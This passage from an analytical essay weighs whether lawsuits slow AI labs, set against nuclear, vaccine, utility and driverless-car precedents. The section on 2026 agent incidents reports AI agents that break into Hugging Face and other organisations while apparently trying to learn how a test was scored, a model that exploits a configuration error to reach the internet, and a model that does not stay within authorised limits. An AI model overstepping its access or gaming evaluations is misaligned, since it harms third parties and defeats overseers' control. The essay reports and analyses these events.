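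But PG&E lost only a few days' sales by cutting the power. It is a monopoly in most of its area, so its customers could not switch to another supplier. Most of the harm fell on other people, who threw away spoiled food, closed their businesses or worried about medical equipment at home. In 2023 California's highest court ruled that customers could not sue PG&E over the blackouts. PG&E therefore had to pay for fires but not for blackouts, which gave it a reason to cut more power than was good for the public.

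The bankruptcy also left many victims without full compensation. PG&E promised them $13.5 billion, but half of that was in its own shares, and the trust that managed the money could pay only about 70 percent of what it decided they were owed.

California eased the threat in July 2019 by creating a $21 billion fund for future wildfires, half paid by the electricity companies' shareholders and half by customers. A company that holds a safety certificate from the state can draw on the fund, and the law limits how much it may have to repay. After a fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 threatened to exhaust the fund, legislators voted to add $18 billion. Electricity companies kept much of their incentive to prevent fires, and they had to satisfy a regulator to get the protection.

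### Automated driving

The self-driving car industry is the closest of these to AI development, and its companies compete for a large future market. General Motors owned Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Later that month California regulators suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country.

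The press reported that Cruise paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. A regulator had stopped Cruise's cars in California within weeks of the accident, long before a court could have done so. The loss of public trust then made it hard for Cruise to start again. When General Motors gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, faced the same liability law in the same city and continued to expand.

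The carmakers that gave up eyes-off driving in 2026 had suffered no comparable accident. Kessler attributed their decision to fear of liability, but he inferred this himself, and the companies' own explanations are plausible. According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), Mercedes charged €6,000 to €9,000 for its Level 3 system, which worked only in good weather, on motorways, at up to 95 km/h and behind another vehicle. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, adds that the company was having difficulties with its suppliers.

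BMW's system was similarly limited. S&P Global (2026) reports that the system needed expensive laser sensors, radar and weather data, and that it switched itself off often enough to disappoint customers. In March, BMW's head of research and development said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that the company would return to it if that changed. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW removed the system when it updated the 7 Series.

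Both companies are selling Level 2 systems instead. BMW can offer its system in 60 countries, and Mercedes designed its system to drive from door to door under the driver's supervision, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). A system that works on most roads would probably sell better than one confined to some motorways, even if the law treated crashes in both the same way.

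The timing also weakens Kessler's explanation. When Mercedes began offering Level 3 in 2021, it was already more likely to be blamed for a crash while its system was driving. If that risk had been decisive, Mercedes would have had the same reason not to start. Kessler could reply that liability was one of the costs that made the system unprofitable, or that the carmakers limited it to such easy conditions because they feared crashes. Both may be partly true, but nobody has shown how much liability contributed, and in any case few customers wanted the option that the carmakers withdrew.

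### Why governments removed the threat

Government intervened in five of these industries to keep them operating. It wanted private companies to build reactors, children to get vaccines, patients to get pacemakers, and California to have electricity. In 1994 Congress also wanted to revive small-aircraft manufacturing, which had once employed many more Americans.

Governments have been less helpful to companies when people could do without the product or buy it elsewhere. Dozens of companies went bankrupt over asbestos, and Congress debated but never passed a national fund that would have ended the lawsuits. By then most manufacturers had found substitutes for asbestos, so the country had little reason to rescue the companies that made it. Nobody needed to rescue the robotaxi company Cruise either, because passengers could ride with Waymo.

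Liability is less of a threat to a company that expects the government to bear some of its losses, so the company may take too little care. Trout calls this "charity hazard". In the earlier example, the $1 trillion lab saved $10 billion a year by slowing down if it was certain to pay for a disaster. If it thought there was an even chance that the government would take over the claims and rescue its owners, it would save only $5 billion a year. A lab that supplied the army, hospitals and much of the economy could reasonably expect some help.

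Rescues also tended to bring more regulation or to depend on existing regulation. Reactor owners had to have licences, the government tested vaccines, and California's electricity companies needed safety certificates. Regulators also approved aircraft and implants, and carmakers needed permission to sell eyes-off driving. So none of these histories shows how an industry would behave if the fear of lawsuits were its only restraint, as Sacks would like it to be for AI.

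### How AI labs compare

These companies weighed liability against what they would lose by stopping, and most had little to lose. The table compares their positions with a frontier lab's.

| Industry | What a company lost by stopping | Could a rival take its place? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Uncertain future profits | Only one willing to bear the same liability | Capped liability and paid part of it |
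| Vaccines | Modest sales compared with the claims | Hardly, because others faced the same claims | Took over liability, then set up a fund |
| Light aircraft | Sales in a shrinking market | Yes, including sellers of used aircraft | Barred most claims over old aircraft |
| Implant materials | A tiny part of its sales | Some suppliers stayed, with stricter terms | Exempted suppliers |
| PG&E's power lines | A few days' sales | No | Created a fund and limited repayments |
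| Driverless taxis | A costly bid for a large future market | Yes | Suspended Cruise's permits |
| Eyes-off driving | Sales of an unpopular option | Yes | Nothing comparable |
| Frontier AI | Possible leadership of a very large market | Yes | Undecided |

DuPont could give up implants with little effect on its revenue, but Anthropic would lose most of its business if it gave up frontier models. An expected liability of a few billion dollars a year would have driven every manufacturer out of the vaccine market in 1976, but a successful AI lab might regard it as an ordinary cost.

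Rivalry makes the difference larger. In 1976 the insurers withdrew from all the vaccine manufacturers, so no company could gain an advantage by going ahead alone. PG&E had no competitor in most of its area. A lab that stopped training would expect another lab to take its customers and staff, as Waymo gained from Cruise's absence. The comparison most favorable to Sacks is the early nuclear industry, where several companies were competing to lead a new technology and still threatened to stay out. However, they did not yet have large revenues that depended on reactors, and they were partly bargaining for protection.

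Insurers and suppliers also have less power over AI labs than they had over these industries. Vaccine manufacturers would not proceed without insurance, but the leading labs have kept training models while insurers exclude many AI risks from their policies. The suppliers that might stop a lab are those that provide its chips and data centres. Google and Amazon would lose far more by withdrawing than DuPont did, because they have enormous contracts with Anthropic and own part of it. They might still withdraw if courts began to hold them responsible for what labs did with their equipment, since victims could claim much more money from them than from most labs.

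The government would have strong reasons to relieve AI labs if lawsuits ever held them back. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and officials who worry about China would not want American labs to stop for long. Some legislators have already proposed shielding AI developers from liability. But some voters fear that more advanced AI would escape human control, a fear that vaccines and electricity did not raise. If a disaster made AI unpopular, Congress might let the labs go bankrupt, as it did with asbestos companies.

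Protection from liability can also take years to arrive. Congress protected the swine flu vaccine manufacturers less than three months after Merrell broke off its talks, but implant makers waited eight years for Congress to exempt their suppliers, and Cessna waited eight years for the law that led it to resume making small planes. AI models improve so quickly that even a two-year delay would be a substantial slowdown. But liability would cause such a delay only if the labs feared it as much as the vaccine manufacturers did.

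## What AI labs did under legal threat in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have faced large lawsuits since at least 2023, and Anthropic told a judge that one of them could threaten its business. Some labs slowed down for a while in 2026. Fear of lawsuits may have been the reason, but the labs also had security problems to fix, customers to keep and regulators to satisfy. The size of each threat, the order of events and the labs' own explanations help separate these causes.

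### The copyright case against Anthropic

In August 2024 three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. But he did not accept that the exception covered Anthropic's permanent library of millions of books from pirate websites.

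On 17 July 2025 the judge made *Bartz v. Anthropic* a class action, so the writers could sue on behalf of other people who held registered copyrights in the pirated books. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Anthropic had downloaded about five million copies from one pirate library in 2021 and at least two million from another in 2022.

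American copyright law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 per work without proof of the owner's losses, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. Obsolete's *Anthropic faces potentially business ending copyright* calculated that minimum awards for two million works would cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and maximum awards for five million would cost $750 billion. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025) put its annual revenue at about $4 billion.

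Anthropic asked Alsup to halt the case while it appealed. In its motion, Anthropic (2025) warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages and described itself as the smallest of the companies facing such lawsuits. A week later it told the appeals court that damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). A verdict could have hurt the company even before an appeal, because a defendant who wants to delay payment normally has to post a bond for the full amount. Anthropic was losing money and said it might not be able to get one.

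Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, since it wanted the court to stop the case. Obsolete also pointed out that judges often cut enormous awards, sometimes to a small fraction of what the jury chose. Alsup refused the request on 11 August, writing in *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025) that Anthropic's prediction of ruin "piles assumption upon assumption". Two days later, Anthropic filed an emergency motion with the appeals court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025). It had agreed to settle by the end of the month, and on 5 September the two sides announced that it would pay $1.5 billion.

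The settlement covers about 480,000 titles at roughly $3,000 each, far fewer than seven million because the pirate libraries held many duplicates and many books without an American registration. For 480,000 works, damages could legally have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. The top of that range still exceeded the company's value in March, and in July nobody knew how short the list of titles would be.

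This is the best example so far of a lawsuit that might have bankrupted a frontier lab, but Anthropic did not slow down. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, 19 days after the class ruling, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. Between the two releases, it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, about three times the March figure. News of the settlement, though not the amount, had come out a week before the announcement, so investors knew that the worst danger was probably passing. But the press had reported funding talks at a valuation of more than $100 billion the day before the class ruling, and the ruling evidently did not end them.

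The lawsuit may have made Anthropic more eager to raise money. A few days after the class ruling, Amodei told staff in a memo that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, despite his misgivings about enriching dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the September round. The companies in Gormley and Matsa's study behaved similarly, growing to survive the lawsuits they expected. However, Amodei justified the decision by the need to keep up with rivals, and he would probably have wanted the money even without the lawsuit.

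Training its next model more slowly would not have reduced the damages Anthropic faced, because it had already downloaded the books. The case is therefore a poor test of how a lab would respond to liability for accidents a future model might cause. But it shows that a lab can face possible ruin without becoming more cautious about its pace in general.

Before anyone sued, legal risk had already changed how Anthropic obtained books. According to company records quoted in Alsup's June ruling, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the lawsuit, it hired an expert to obtain books in other ways, and it later bought and scanned millions. According to the class ruling, Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" when it stopped using the pirated copies.

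That detail is good evidence for Sacks and Kessler, because the mere possibility of a lawsuit led a lab to give up something that made its models better. But the lab then spent money on legal replacements of the same quality. It took more care without slowing down, much as the chemical plants Akey and Appel studied adjusted their precautions without changing their output.

The settlement also shows how a potentially ruinous claim can be settled for far less. The writers might have lost on appeal, and Anthropic wanted to avoid the risk of a $72 billion verdict, so both had reason to agree on a much smaller sum. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, about 2 percent of the maximum. That was less than 12 days' revenue at the rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, which was more than $47 billion a year. Executives who expect to settle on similar terms will fear a lawsuit much less than the largest possible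 verdict would suggest.

A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, some authors and publishers had opted out and were still pursuing their own cases. HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* explains that Anthropic must also destroy its pirated files. The settlement did not require the company to withdraw any model.

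### Deaths, self-harm and new rules for teenagers

Lawsuits over harm to children had a more visible effect on products. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters for users to talk to. The company announced new safety measures the same day. In December, the same week two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and the ban took effect in November.

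Character.AI was earning only tens of millions of dollars a year, so one or two large jury awards in these lawsuits could have bankrupted it. Giving up its youngest users would also lose it fairly little income, since by the company's own account they made up less than a tenth of the total. It therefore stopped the part of its business that brought more risk than income.

But Character.AI had no frontier training to slow down. Competition and cost had already led it to stop building the largest models after a $2.7 billion deal with Google in August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit. Its interim chief executive told the *Financial Times* that training such models had become "insanely expensive".

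Politicians and regulators were also pressing Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots in September 2025. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits contributed to this pressure, because parents who had sued also testified in the Senate. Much of the lawsuits' effect may therefore have come from making Congress more likely to act, which gives less support to people who want lawsuits instead of new laws.

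OpenAI's changes followed a lawsuit even more closely. Adam Raine's parents sued the company on 26 August 2025. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* lists the changes they asked the court to order, including age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the suit and introduced them at the end of September. It then began estimating users' ages to treat teenagers differently.

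The lawsuit probably at least hurried these changes, given their timing and their overlap with the parents' demands. The FTC's inquiry also covered OpenAI, but the company had promised parental controls before that inquiry began. In October Altman wrote that OpenAI would relax other restrictions for most adults, after making ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health.

The legal claims against OpenAI were small relative to the company's value. By August 2026 it faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and public danger, according to Axios. If it lost all of them and paid $50 million in each, it would owe $600 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued it in March.

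OpenAI also kept releasing models. Lawyers filed seven more cases against it on 6 November 2025, and it released GPT-5.1 six days later. In early December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT because Google was catching up, and GPT-5.2 followed within two weeks. The Raine family's lawsuit probably hurried changes to ChatGPT, but Google's progress influenced OpenAI's speed much more.

Hyperdimensional presents the Raine case as an example of courts working as they should. GPT-4o tended to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy), a danger that the European Union's AI Act and the main bills in Colorado and California did not mention. People who follow AI had already noticed it, but the lawsuit could bring it before a court without waiting for a new law, which is an advantage of liability over rules written in advance. But the court could consider the danger only because someone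 had died, and Amodei fears a first accident too large to learn from.

New cases have slightly increased the legal threat. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University want to hold OpenAI liable, and the company has asked a federal court to dismiss their claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

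### The agent incidents of 2026

The only clear cases of labs training models more slowly came after their agents attacked other people's computers. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

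In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

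OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with internal uses that let them operate other software. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This delayed a release, but OpenAI returned to training three days later.

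### Whether lawsuits caused the pauses

OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful by the time it paused in August. Before the July attack, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged help to school shooters. By late August, more than a dozen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to Axios. The FTC was also investigating several labs. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

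On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that he filed the request in Highlands County. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the injunction would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing new models without safeguards from an outside party and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

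That request could not have caused OpenAI's September pause, which began eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed the request. The court had still not ruled on it by 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

In OpenAI's reply to Florida, its spokesman said the company had already stopped training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. A lab that has paused voluntarily can argue that it needs no court order, so a legal threat gives it an incentive to publicise the pause even if it stopped for other reasons. The spokesman also said any rules should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI would naturally object to a restriction that let its rivals move ahead.

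The damages from the incidents were far from ruinous. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If 100 of them each proved losses of $10 million, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, or about 0.1 percent of its March valuation. Investors do not seem to have expected much worse. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was trying to raise money at the higher valuation the day after Uthmeier's request.

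A defender of Sacks could reply that the labs were worried about liability for a future accident. In the earlier example, a near miss might persuade a $1 trillion lab that its yearly chance of a ruinous disaster was 4 percent instead of 2 percent. Its expected liability would then double from $20 billion to $40 billion, even if nobody sued over the near miss. This is plausible, and nobody outside the labs can rule it out. But the labs have cited security reasons, and what they did during the pauses fits that explanation well.

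During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on, moved between systems and reached the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its monitoring and restarted training without internet access. The company resumed training when this work was far enough along, although the legal threat was growing. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later reported several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

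Security and liability are hard to separate completely as motives, because a lab that fears a negligence claim would also repair its defences. But negligence law gives a lab no reason to stay slow once it has taken reasonable care, so the law would encourage a pause for repairs followed by a return to full training. OpenAI gave the lengths of two pauses, which add up to 25 days, and the first covered only part of its training.

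Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab may pause training without facing a lawsuit like Florida's. Florida and the eight states sued only OpenAI, but Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents. Anthropic may still have feared liability, because it faced the FTC's investigation and possible claims from the three organisations.

Customers are more likely to have influenced what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. A bank will not give an agent access to its systems if the agent might go beyond its instructions. OpenAI would have lost sales by releasing such a model, and could also have faced product liability claims. Sacks named both pressures, and they explain a delayed release better than they explain other kinds of slowdown.

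Employees may matter too, since the labs compete for a small number of researchers. Common Dreams reports that David Robinson, a safety official at OpenAI, resigned in protest in October and warned that the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear meltdown. He left after the pauses, so his resignation cannot have caused them, but OpenAI may have known that other employees shared his concerns.

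Federal regulators had not ordered any of these pauses, and President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The labs could still have hoped to prevent stricter rules or persuade officials that they took safety seriously. Security is the best-documented cause of the pauses, but liability, customers, staff and regulators may each have contributed. The dates and the companies' statements do not show that liability alone would have stopped training, even briefly.

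By December OpenAI's two training pauses were over, but Anthropic was still delaying its next model's training until January 2027. That is the longest known delay to a lab's training in this period, and Anthropic attributed it to security and alignment.

### Lawsuits that ask a judge to stop training

On 12 November four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Scripps News, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite recent cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

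The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They also claim that the labs are creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with the public's health, safety or property, as a factory does when it fills a town with poisonous smoke. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, told Common Dreams that the court should act before the risks cause "devastating and irreversible harm".

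If the groups won, the labs would slow down because a judge had ordered them to and could punish them for disobeying, not because they feared having to pay damages. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under California's unfair practices law. They can obtain only court orders and the return of money or property that a company took from them. A victory on that claim could therefore halt a lab's research, but it would not cost the lab a ruinous sum.

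A court order would avoid several weaknesses of ordinary liability. The groups would not have to wait for a disaster, and it would not matter whether a lab could afford to compensate the victims. An order covering all five companies would also prevent any of them from overtaking the others, though it would not bind Chinese labs. But the judge would have to decide what counted as safe enough for training to resume. Sacks wanted liability to replace an agency that approves new models, yet the judge would be doing that agency's work with fewer experts.

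The groups face serious obstacles. They must show that they lost money or property themselves. To meet that requirement, they say they had to divert resources from other work, an argument similar to one that California's highest court accepted from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). They must also persuade a judge to stop some of the country's most valuable companies from doing their main work, largely because of harm that has not yet happened. The case was only a few weeks old in December.

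According to Hindustan Times, the eight states want both financial penalties and an order in their cases that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The penalties might influence OpenAI's decisions, whereas under the order OpenAI would no longer control one of the most important ones.

These cases also discourage candour. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*), and the non-profit groups quote Amodei and Musk. An executive who reads those complaints may decide it is safer to say less about the dangers.

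Consumers are suing the labs for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. A lab's lawyers must therefore warn it about both going too fast and slowing down together with its rivals.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argues that the labs are already subject to strong laws, which enforcers should use now. She notes that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies proceed past the first stage. But she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent oversight as well, so she is another supporter of liability who would not rely on it alone.

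### How labs have tried to limit their liability

A company that fears lawsuits can also try to change the law. In the running example, slowing down would cost the $1 trillion lab $30 billion a year and halve its expected liability of $20 billion. A liability shield, a law that caps or removes such claims, could save the lab the whole $20 billion without slowing it down. A $100 million lobbying campaign with a 5 percent chance of winning a shield would save it an expected $1 billion in the first year.

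Labs first fought over liability in California in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue the developers of the most advanced models if they failed to take reasonable care and serious harm resulted. The Argument describes liability as one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Meta objected that many companies help build an AI product, so the original developer should not necessarily be held responsible for what the product does. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot stop someone from using it in a bomb.

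The Argument replied that companies design their chatbots in great detail, and that most people use a model through a service its developer controls. This reply is convincing for ChatGPT but, as the article accepts, less so for a model that someone has downloaded and retrained.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove most enforcement before harm occurred and focus on holding labs responsible for catastrophes they had caused. After legislators made some of its changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

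Anthropic's original position was close to the one Sacks takes now. Two years later, Amodei called for powers to block dangerous training, which suggests he no longer thinks liability is enough.

In 2026 OpenAI reportedly backed an Illinois bill that would shield AI labs from claims over catastrophic harm, and Anthropic reportedly opposed it. The bill would remove the threat of liability in the cases where Sacks expects it to work. OpenAI's support suggests that it takes the threat seriously, which helps his argument, but also that it would rather remove the threat than slow down because of it. Anthropic may have opposed the bill because it expects to be more careful than its rivals or would gain from looking responsible.

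A federal law could have a similar effect by overriding state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had asked for federal relief from state AI rules, while Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

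Federal pre-emption would not necessarily protect labs from lawsuits. The 2025 proposal exempted laws that treat AI like everything else, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived. A law written for AI, such as California's AB 316, would have been at greater risk. But negligence law is mostly state law, so Congress could override those claims too by passing a broader law.

Meta, Google and OpenAI also lobbied over copyright, urging the Trump administration in 2025 to treat AI training as fair use, according to Obsolete. Anthropic, which faced the largest known claim, did not mention copyright in its submission.

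The table sets the main episodes side by side. The entries on cause are judgments based on timing and stated reasons.

| Episode | Threat beside the company | What it changed | Kind of slowdown | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright case, 2024–2026 | Possibly ruinous, but settled for $1.5 billion | Bought books instead of pirating them | None | Legal risk, for the change in books |
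| Character.AI and harm to minors, 2024–2026 | Possibly ruinous for a small company | Barred under-18s from open-ended chats | Restricted a product | Lawsuits, regulators and publicity together |
| OpenAI and self-harm, 2025–2026 | Very small so far | Added parental controls and age estimates | Restricted a product | Lawsuits, with pressure from regulators |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Small, unless a worse accident followed | Repaired its security and cut off internet access | Slower training for a few weeks | Security |
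| Anthropic's paused training environments, 2026 | Small, unless a worse accident followed | Stopped its riskier training for several weeks | Slower training, in part | Security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown, since it was never released | Shelved the model | Delayed a release | Failed safety tests, with customers and liability as possible reasons to heed them |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No particular lawsuit | Moved the start of training to January 2027 | Slower training | Security and alignment |
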